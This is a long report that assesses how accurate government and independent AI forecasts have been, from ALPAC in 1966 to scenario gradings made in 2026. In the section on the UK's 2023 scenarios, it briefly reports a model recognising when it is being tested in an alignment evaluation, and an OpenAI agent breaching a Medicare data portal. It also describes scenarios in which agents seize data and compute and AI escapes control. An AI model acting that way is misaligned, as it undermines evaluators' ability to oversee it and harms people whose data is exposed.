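| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The delay grows from left to right because the company waits again for each new generation of models. It still amounts to only months because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is not much worse.

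These results depend on the model's assumptions. Lifland's figures for the waiting periods assume that the rule applies to every improvement throughout the period, and his ranges are wide. A forecaster who thinks the feedback loop is weak would expect the waiting periods to slow progress less, because delaying the use of a better AI researcher matters little if AI researchers are not driving progress. The same forecaster might expect the six-week delay to matter more than Lifland does, if progress comes mainly from large training runs. The disagreement about r therefore matters to a government choosing between such policies, because it affects both when to expect AGI and which policy to expect to work.

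## How accurate were government AI forecasts before 2020?

Governments have been making official judgements about AI since the 1960s, and many of these are old enough to check, unlike today's forecasts of AGI. Some were reviews of whether a field deserved its funding, others were plans with dated targets, and only a few were forecasts in the strict sense. Officials may set a target they expect to miss, in order to attract money or give engineers something to aim at, so a missed target is evidence of bad forecasting only if the planners expected to meet it.

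### ALPAC on machine translation

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated simple Russian sentences into readable English. US agencies then spent about $20 million in ten years on machine translation and related work before they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) found in *Language and Machines* (1966) that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help and that no such system was "in immediate prospect". The committee could not rule out a sudden success but thought one "very unlikely".

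The committee had good evidence. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct its machine translations, and the corrected versions took longer and cost more than ordinary translations. In a test using physics texts, readers of raw machine translations were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. There was also little need for the technology. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. ALPAC called early results like those of 1954 "deceptively encouraging" because the researchers had used simple or specially selected text.

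ALPAC gave no date, so its forecast is hard to prove wrong, but the judgement held for decades. In 2016 White House officials wrote that machine translation had become usable only "in the last several years". That is a strict standard for "usable", since the US Air Force was already using rough machine translations in the 1970s and a Canadian system began translating weather bulletins in 1977.

Victor Yngve, an MIT researcher whom the committee quoted, thought adequate translation would have to wait until machines could "understand" the text. He was right that the problem was very hard, but he misjudged what a useful solution would require. By the late 2000s, millions of people were using systems that relied on statistical patterns learned from existing translations, without anything most people would call understanding.

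It is unclear how much ALPAC's advice helped to make its own forecast come true. A letter at the front of the report mentions a fear that the report might end support for computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers. The committee's chairman therefore recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for that work. But Hutchins (1996) notes that most funded research on language processing at the time was on full-scale machine translation, so cutting translation funding would also hurt computational linguistics. Nelson (1967) found only a small number of US institutions with translation projects. Some work continued, for example at Wayne State University, and the translation company Pangeanic considers the report's impact exaggerated in some respects.

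### Lighthill on artificial intelligence

Britain's Science Research Council faced a similar decision in 1972, when it was receiving more and more requests to fund AI. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view. McCarthy, one of AI's founders, wrote in his critical response, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, that the council wanted this view to help it decide on those requests. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and his survey appeared with their replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

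Some scientists had written to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machines might be more intelligent than people by 2000. Lighthill was sceptical, and neither prediction came true on time. He also called progress in speech recognition and machine translation very disappointing, and few people disputed this.

Lighthill's view of how the field fitted together has held up less well. He divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and the building of robots, which was supposed to link the other two. He thought the robot work had disappointed most, and that without it the other two overlapped only slightly. But the neural networks that now recognise speech, translate and help to prove theorems descend from early models of nerve cells. An idea from his nervous-system category therefore solved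 many of the problems in his automation category, although the networks are very loose copies of the brain and so do not show that the robot builders of 1973 were right.

The overview in the archived edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. Less funding would have slowed British progress and made Lighthill's scepticism look more accurate. But it cannot fully explain why his scepticism looked accurate, because American laboratories kept working through the 1970s and 1980s and did not build an all-purpose intelligence either.

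### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge and converse with their users. The planners wanted a machine that could perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as existing machines. Early plans also included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy.

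The project cost about $400 million. By 1992 its largest prototypes had roughly reached the bottom of the planned speed range, but the planners had cut back the work on speech and translation years earlier. Hardly anyone wanted the machines, because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap. As with the chip industry's roadmaps, the engineers came closer to the hardware target than to the abilities the hardware was meant to provide. The planners were right that people would one day consult computers in everyday language, but this happened about thirty years later than they had hoped, and with systems that learned from text rather than the logical rules on which they had based the project.

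Fear of Japan helped DARPA win support for its Strategic Computing programme in 1983. DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years and promised three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

By 1987 the vehicle could follow a test road at about 20 kilometres an hour, but it crossed open ground at about 3. DARPA ended that part of the programme soon afterwards. Robot vehicles first completed a long desert course in 2005, when five finished DARPA's 212-kilometre Grand Challenge. The year before, the best entrant had stopped within 12 kilometres of the start. Speech recognition came much closer to schedule. The plan called for a vocabulary of 10,000 words by the early 1990s, and by about 1994 DARPA's contractors had systems that could transcribe news text with a 20,000-word vocabulary, getting roughly one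 word in ten wrong. But the speakers were reading aloud in quiet rooms, whereas a pilot would be talking in a noisy cockpit. One of the most useful results was a program for planning the movement of troops and supplies, which the US military used in the Gulf War. It was not part of the three demonstrations.

On this evidence both programmes missed most of their goals for intelligent behaviour, as SyNAPSE and the Human Brain Project did later. It is harder to tell whether their managers forecast badly, because neither programme published probabilities. If a manager had given each of ten demonstrations a 30 per cent chance and three had succeeded, the programme would have looked like a failure but the forecasts would have been very good. The clearest forecasting error came from the American and European commentators who expected Japan's project to succeed and leave their own industries behind.

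### The White House report of October 2016

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) comes much closer to a real forecast. In the covering letter, two of President Obama's science and technology advisers wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to show broad intelligence at or above the human level within 20 years, or by October 2036. The main text puts general AI "at least decades" away, a view it attributes to a consensus of private-sector experts. The council defined general AI as a system at least as capable as a person across "the full range of cognitive tasks", which is stricter than most definitions used today.

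The council gave two main reasons. The first was that earlier forecasters had been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The second was that the council thought a "broad chasm" separated narrow AI from general AI, because each narrow application seemed to need its own methods.

The second reason failed quickly. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each, and later models added mathematics and programming. When the council asked researchers which milestones would show that general AI was getting closer, they suggested a robot that could do all routine housework, a single method that worked for many more kinds of problem, and progress on transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to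 another. Language models have largely met the last two, but no robot can yet do all the housework. An official who had checked this list every few years would have had good reason to forecast an earlier date.

"Consensus" was also a strong word for what experts believed at the time. In a footnote, the council gives a range for general AI from 2030 to centuries away, and 2030 is well within the 20 years. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, reprints another passage citing a survey in which half the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Someone who gives those odds would hardly call human-level AI by 2036 very unlikely. However, the council described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain, and Obama mentioned "three decades, five decades" in an interview that MIRI also quotes.

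Some people objected at once, including Hibbard (2016), whose *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* mocked the OSTP report's comparison of AI's promise with that of mobile computing. He suspected that the officials knew better and did not want to alarm the public. If he was right, the report is a poor record of what they believed, which is a general problem with published government forecasts.

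The 20-year forecast could still turn out to be correct. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who also used a strict definition, still think AGI is unlikely by 2036. But the forecast now looks too confident, and the council relied on it when advising that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy".

### China's plan of July 2017

China's State Council set targets in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan for the size of a "core" AI industry and a much larger group of related industries at three dates.

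| Year | General aim | Core industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2025 | lead the world in some technologies and uses | 400 billion | 5 trillion |
| 2030 | be the world's main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |

China met the first target for the core industry, but estimates of the margin differ. For 2020, a research academy under the industry ministry put the AI industry at about 300 billion yuan, while the consultancy iResearch put the core industry at about 150 billion. iResearch's figure for related industries was well short of 1 trillion. In 2023 the ministry put the core industry at 500 billion yuan, which would mean it passed the 2025 target about two years early.

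The general aims are harder to judge. China was strong in face recognition in 2020 but had no equivalent of GPT-3. By 2025 companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were releasing some of the best models that anyone could download, so there is a fair case that China led in "some" technologies. The 2030 aims are not yet due.

These results are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the government could help to meet its own targets. Ministries, provinces and cities backed the plan with funds and subsidies, and officials decided which companies counted as AI companies. The plan named five main research directions, including swarm intelligence and the analysis of big data, but not large language models, which later became the centre of the industry. China met its target for the industry's size without predicting the technology that would matter most, while the reverse happened to Japan's planners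 in the 1980s.

### Fifty years of Japanese surveys

Japan has much better evidence of how accurate official forecasts usually are than six well-known cases, which cannot show what is typical. Its government has surveyed experts on the future of science and technology about every five years since 1971, and has later checked the results. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which organisers put the same questions to the same experts at least twice and show them the group's answers in between. Each survey covers hundreds of "topics", such as the practical use of a certain kind of solar cell, and reports the median year the experts predicted for each.

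Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) reports a check of the first five surveys, in which twelve expert panels judged about 70 per cent of the topics to be fully or partly realised. 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a later check of 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys. The Japanese institute first looked for press releases and news reports, then sent unclear cases to a network of experts, and finally held review meetings. The share was again about 70 per cent.

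That figure depends heavily on counting forecasts that were only partly realized. The next table, from 未来工学研究所's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), shows how the forecasts in each of the first five surveys stood about 20 years later.

| Survey | Topics in survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
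| Second (1977) | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics may have fallen because the mix of topics changed, so the fall does not prove that the experts were getting worse. They expected about 24 per cent of the first survey's topics to be realised fairly soon, compared with under 2 per cent of the fifth's. Later surveys also asked more often whether a technology would come into wide use. Panels find this hard to judge and tend to mark such topics as partly realised.

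A larger problem is that the panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it was often hard to tell when a development had happened. A topic that came true 15 years late counts the same as one that came true on time. The 70 per cent therefore measures whether experts chose developments that eventually happened. It provides almost no evidence of how well they predicted dates, which Congress has asked for.

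Some forecast dates were far too early and others far too late. In 1977 experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. The date was later in each subsequent survey that Yokoo lists, and in the ninth survey, in 2009, experts expected a drug to be developed in 2023. Experts in the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the method, because a median hides the answers of the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

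Repeating the questions does not clearly fix this. Yokoo and Koshiba studied the effect of a second round in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*. The median moved in about a fifth of topics, usually to a date two or three years later. In about half of them, the range of answers narrowed to around five years. The experts therefore agreed more, but that is useful only if they were converging on the right answer.

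The scoring of AI topics could be generous. In 1992 experts expected AI that mimics the brain's thought processes by 2017, and in 2009 a panel marked this as partly realised, several years before the deep-learning boom. Voice-input programming, which experts in 1977 had expected by 1996, counted as unrealised because of "low needs". That judgement is now out of date, since people describe programs aloud to AI agents that write them.

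Japan still runs these surveys. *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), an invitation to take part from NISTEP, the government institute that runs them, describes a twelfth round with about 836 topics up to 2055.

### Military and other technology forecasts

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, tested forecasts more like those the Pentagon committee had to make. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and at least four of them scored each statement. A technology counted as available if any developed country had a finished and tested system, was selling one, or was using one, even experimentally.

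The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87 over 38 statements, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65 over 43.

These scores are impressive for such long horizons, but several choices make them hard to interpret. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and removed the forecasters' hedges, so "possible, if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. Some statements contradicted each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform, so one of them was likely to be right. The study also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that every weapon already in development in the 1990s would exist by 2020. Finally, it scores only what forecasters mentioned, although Kott and Perconti accept that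 failing to foresee an important technology is just as serious an error, because it can leave an army unprepared.

Fye and colleagues found far lower accuracy in a 2013 study of several hundred varied technology forecasts. As Kott and Perconti summarise it, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those for 11 years or more. Forecasts made with numerical methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate about when something would happen, while experts' forecasts were more accurate about whether it would happen at all. Forecasters were about as likely to predict an event too early as too late.

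Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if its timing was off by no more than 30 per cent of the predicted interval. A forecast made in 1992 for 2012 had to come true between 2006 and 2018. The Japanese forecast of livestock cloning fails under that rule because Dolly was born far earlier than predicted. It would pass under Kott and Perconti's rule, or if judged by a Delphi panel, because the technology existed by the predicted year.

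Research outside the army also found that forecasts about information do better. Albright's 2002 study, which Kott and Perconti cite, checked a list of 100 innovations that two American futurists had published in 1967 as forecasts for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggested that forecasters had a trend to extend because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967. For most of AI's history there was no such trend in what machines could understand or learn, which may be why AI forecasters did much worse than people who predicted faster computers. AI now has measured trends in compute and task length, so its short-term forecasts could be better than the old record suggests.

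### Optimism and pessimism

The most famous cases make government forecasts look less accurate than they were, because people remember failures, such as a project that cost $1 billion or a report that preceded a funding crisis, far more than successes. In 1971, for example, Japanese experts foresaw a worldwide network for booking travel and hotels, which few people remember. The Delphi record avoids this bias because the panels checked both successes and failures.

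AI forecasts that proved wrong before 1990 were mostly too optimistic, and they came largely from people who were building the systems or asking for money to build them. ALPAC and Lighthill, the outsiders who advised funders, were much better on timing but too pessimistic about which lines of research would prove useful. Both records are useful to forecasters, because a field's promoters may correctly predict what it will achieve even when they misjudge how long it will take.

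By 2016, government forecasters had probably gone from overestimating AI progress to underestimating it. White House officials cited the history of failed promises as a reason for caution, although they also reported that the pace of improvement had surprised AI experts, with the error rate on a well-known image test falling from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015. Forecasters of data centre electricity use similarly overestimated it in 2007 and underestimated it in 2016.

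## How have forecasts made since 2020 held up?

Government forecasters had begun to underestimate AI by 2016, and forecasts made since 2020 test whether their successors did better. Many of these forecasts are for 2030, but AI has advanced fast enough to allow a partial check now.

### The UK's 2023 scenarios

The Government Office for Science meant its 2023 scenarios for 2030 as a planning tool, so a scenario that never happens is not an error. But together the scenarios gave the officials who planned with them a sense of how capable AI might be in 2030, and that can be compared with AI in December 2026.

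| 2023 scenario (capability score) | What AI can do in 2030 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints (1) | write text, with factual errors; struggle with complex reasoning | far exceeded |
| AI "Wild West" (3) | produce text and cloned voices that seem human | largely arrived |
| | produce long, high-quality video | close |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce (4) | automate office work in fields such as IT and accounting | partly arrived, mainly in programming |
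| | run robots and driverless vehicles across the economy | not arrived |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI (5) | plan long tasks, set sub-goals and use software tools | arrived, most reliably in software |
| | do all this with open-source systems that lead the field | open models are some months behind |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (5) | work on one task for days or weeks | arrived for some tasks |
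| | recognise when it is being tested | arrived |
| | do almost any task without specific training, including physical ones | not arrived |

With more than three years to go, AI has most of the listed abilities that need only a computer. The two top-scoring scenarios put highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s, after years of steadier progress. In both, agents were still new as 2030 approached, but programmers were actually relying on them by 2026.

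Some of the dangers have also appeared early. In the Knife's Edge scenario, evaluators can't tell whether a system is safe or just behaving well because it knows they are watching. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the Unpredictable scenario, open-source agents seize data and computing power to reach their goals. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Unlike the agents in the scenario, it came from a leading company rather than open-source developers.

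The office also listed events in 2025 that might lead to each scenario, which are easier to score because that year has passed. In the Wild West scenario, companies from authoritarian states begin to sell capable AI abroad at competitive prices. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, a year after the date on the office's text, so this was a good forecast. In AI Disappoints, an "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis. Instead, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a shortage of data centres pushes developers towards systems tuned for a single field. In fact, developers kept building general models, which then became very good at programming.

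The office got one of these three events right, but the five scenarios contradict one another, so their events could not all have happened. A correct forecast is also weaker evidence of foresight when the other scenarios cover different outcomes.

### What officials changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science revised the scenarios in June 2026 and listed the changes in an annex. It moved the whole capability scale, so Open Frontier, the successor to the Wild West scenario, has a score of 1 where the original had a 3, even though its AI is more capable. AI in Open Frontier writes nearly all code and can run cyberattacks lasting weeks, whereas the Wild West's main advances were in generated text, voices and video.

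In 2023 the lowest score on the scale meant a system limited to "call and response" under human oversight. In 2026 it means a system that can automate many digital tasks, which the office warns is still well beyond the AI of early 2026. A department still using the 2023 scale would have a lowest-progress case that AI had already surpassed.

The top of the scale changed in a less obvious way. In 2023 a score of 5 meant "initial AGI" that could act without human input, "including in the physical world". The 2026 definition requires AI to outperform experts in nearly all cognitive abilities and does not mention physical action. Robots also matter less in the new narratives. They were a key breakthrough in AI Disrupts the Workforce, but in its successor, Transformation Economy, few robots work outside industry and most of the lost jobs are ones people could do remotely.

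Officials also now take the prospect of superhuman AI more seriously. In 2023 they treated superintelligence as a "wildcard", possible but not likely by 2030, and left it out of their five scenarios. In one of the five 2026 scenarios, AI surpasses human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. That is a slightly lower bar than the wildcard, which required AI to beat every human at every task, but the shift is still clear. Officials made two other large changes to keep the scenarios logically consistent. They raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the scenario with mass job losses, because many firms would have to use AI before so many people lost work, and they cut safety from 4 to 1 in the most advanced scenario to match its theme of AI escaping control.

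### How to score a probability

The British scenarios have no probabilities, so nobody can say how wrong they were. For forecasts that do have them, a standard measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Answering 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time.

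In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Three years earlier, superforecasters had put the probability of this at 2.3 per cent and experts had put it at 8.6 per cent. On the Brier scale, where 0 is a perfect forecast and 1 is the worst possible, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts about 0.84.

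One bad score proves little, so the case against these forecasters depends on how they did on other questions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on near-term questions is related to forecasts for the end of the century. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

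Four of those questions measured AI progress. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

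Both groups expected slower progress on all four, so bad luck on a single question is a poor explanation. But the four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all of them wrong. The table is therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but this may be because specialists expect more from their own technology, rather than because they understood it better. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters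 predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

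The organisers found no link between forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions and their beliefs about the risk of human extinction. At least on this evidence, a good record on questions that resolve in three years is weak grounds for trusting someone's view of 2100.

### Forecasts for one year ahead

A later group was more accurate about benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people gave forecasts for the end of that year in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

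| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
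| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters had an advantage on FrontierMath and SWE-bench because OpenAI announced much higher scores for its o3 model while the survey was open. On Cybench, some forecasters expected companies to withhold high scores, since a model that wins hacking contests invites scrutiny.

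They also underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. Actual revenue was nearly double their forecast. The correct starting figure, for the end of 2024, was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that, which was at the high end of what people assumed, gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50 per cent each time, and most of the error came from the forecast for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Many forecasters had not expected AI to usefully help people with little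 training in biology.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. As in the 2022 tournament, near-term results did little to settle the long-term disagreement.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, in which AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The project filled the scenario with numbers so that people could check it, and has graded it twice. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that measured progress over the last nine months of 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

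Individual results varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score rose from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than June, though its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive passages held up well, including one about agents that impress in demonstrations but bungle everyday errands. The race between companies was closer than in the scenario, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine.

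The second grading, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of August, put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Some of the improvement over the first grading may come from a change of questions, because the graders removed older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI. The graders also marked down the section "China Wakes Up", in which Beijing merges its AI projects and puts a high priority on acquiring compute by mid-2026, because they saw no sign that this had happened.

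The length of software tasks that AI can complete at first grew about as fast as *AI 2027* forecast, then fell behind. In February the AI Futures Project found that the length at 80 per cent success was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of its model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph it had originally published, which contained a mistake. The same central run reaches tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November results suggest about 8 hours, if the 80 per cent length is still a fifth of the 50 per cent length. That is shorter by a factor of 15, or nearly four doublings. The model's curve gets steeper over time, so early agreement with it was a weak test.

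Revenue was higher than the scenario forecast. The scenario had the leading company earning at a rate of $55 billion a year in 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion.

Self-grading is a weakness because the AI Futures Project chose which predictions to count and how to average them. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raises the February result from about 65 per cent to 75 per cent or more. The project also admits that some of the scenario's correct statements were already true when it was published. Still, few forecasters publish this much detail about their misses. The scenario's central claim is about 2027, so it cannot be graded yet.

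Another fast forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027. A forum post, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), judges three of its eight main predictions to be on track and one, that open-source models would fade, to be clearly wrong. The other four remain open or are too early to grade. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Because those forecasts came without probabilities, a reader can't tell how bold they were, and so can't judge whether a 48 per cent hit rate is good.

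### Do the errors share a direction?

A popular summary of this record is that people underestimate how fast AI will improve on tests and overestimate how fast it will change the world. Epoch AI quotes a version from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it later.

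The claim about tests fits the older forecasts best. In 2022 and 2023, superforecasters, experts and British officials all expected too little. By 2025, some forecasts were too low and others too high, and SWE-bench scores rose more slowly than both the survey's forecasters and the AI Futures Project had predicted. Forecasters had probably learned from the earlier surprises, and they also had to predict only a year ahead. The exception is mathematics, where AI has continued to beat expectations.

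Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 allow a finer test because they cover several kinds of work and include probabilities. In January she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20 per cent chance. She checked these forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models.

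| Field | Task at 80 per cent | Status in August | Task at 20 per cent | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | solve the hardest Olympiad problem | done, with perfect scores | write a publishable paper from scratch | done in spirit |
| Playing games | play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | match a practised top player at a strategy game | not done |
| Making games | make a simple two-hour story game | probably done | make an excellent ten-hour one | not done |
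| Video | make a coherent four-minute film | close | make a festival-style film of over ten minutes | not done |
| Logistics | organise a child's party | unclear | organise a wedding for 100 guests | far off |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be achieved by the end of December. By August, AI had more or less achieved three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, which is close to what good calibration would produce. She nevertheless thinks AI is reaching such milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected. Success came first in mathematics and games, where a system can easily try again. Organising a wedding requires it to deal with caterers, guests and a budget for months, and one bad decision may be impossible to undo. Cotra also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which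 makes them easier for AI than most real work.

The record for physical technology mostly supports the pattern. Robots have lagged behind the British scenarios, and the tournament's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon removal were also too optimistic, so over-optimism about machinery is not limited to AI.

Revenue is the main counterexample to the idea that forecasters overestimate AI's economic effects. Forecasters who were more excited about AI than almost anyone still underestimated revenue by half, and *AI 2027* underestimated it twice. The British report of 2023 cited an estimate that spending on AI systems would pass $300 billion in 2026. That does not look too high, since the largest technology companies were on course to invest about $700 billion that year, although the two figures measure different things. The idea therefore needs narrowing, because sales and investment can grow quickly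 while output grows slowly, as the gap between coding activity and software releases suggests. A company can buy access to a model in minutes, but it may take years to reorganise its work around one.

The survey and *AI 2027* both overestimated public attention to AI, but they used a question that asks Americans to name the country's single most important problem. Someone can worry a good deal about AI and still answer "the cost of living". In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot, showing a level of concern that the question had missed. The forecasters may have been partly right about public opinion but wrong about how that question would measure it.

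### Official and independent forecasts

Official bodies and independent forecasters have seldom forecast the same thing. The closest match is the length of software tasks that AI can complete, where the official forecasts of progress were too slow. For November 2026, the OECD's fastest curve gave 11 hours at 50 per cent success, but the measured length was 40 hours. Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, while the AI Futures Project's central run gave far too long a task length at 80 per cent success. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the OECD's forecast was about seven months behind measured progress, Cotra's was about three months behind, and the AI Futures Project's was about fourteen months ahead.

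Cotra had the smallest error, but she made her forecast in January 2026, nine months after *AI 2027* appeared. The OECD published a month after Cotra, which makes its slow starting rate harder to justify.

On China, the British officials did better than the forecasters who expected fast progress. They described cheap, capable models from authoritarian states a year in advance. *Situational Awareness* predicted that open-source models would fade, a claim that Chinese companies did most to disprove, and *AI 2027* had China centralising its projects too early. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says *AI 2027* got the gap between Chinese and American models roughly right, at about six months in the scenario and four by one measure, though it suspects the true gap is larger. But the officials hedged across five scenarios, whereas the other two forecasts each committed to one.

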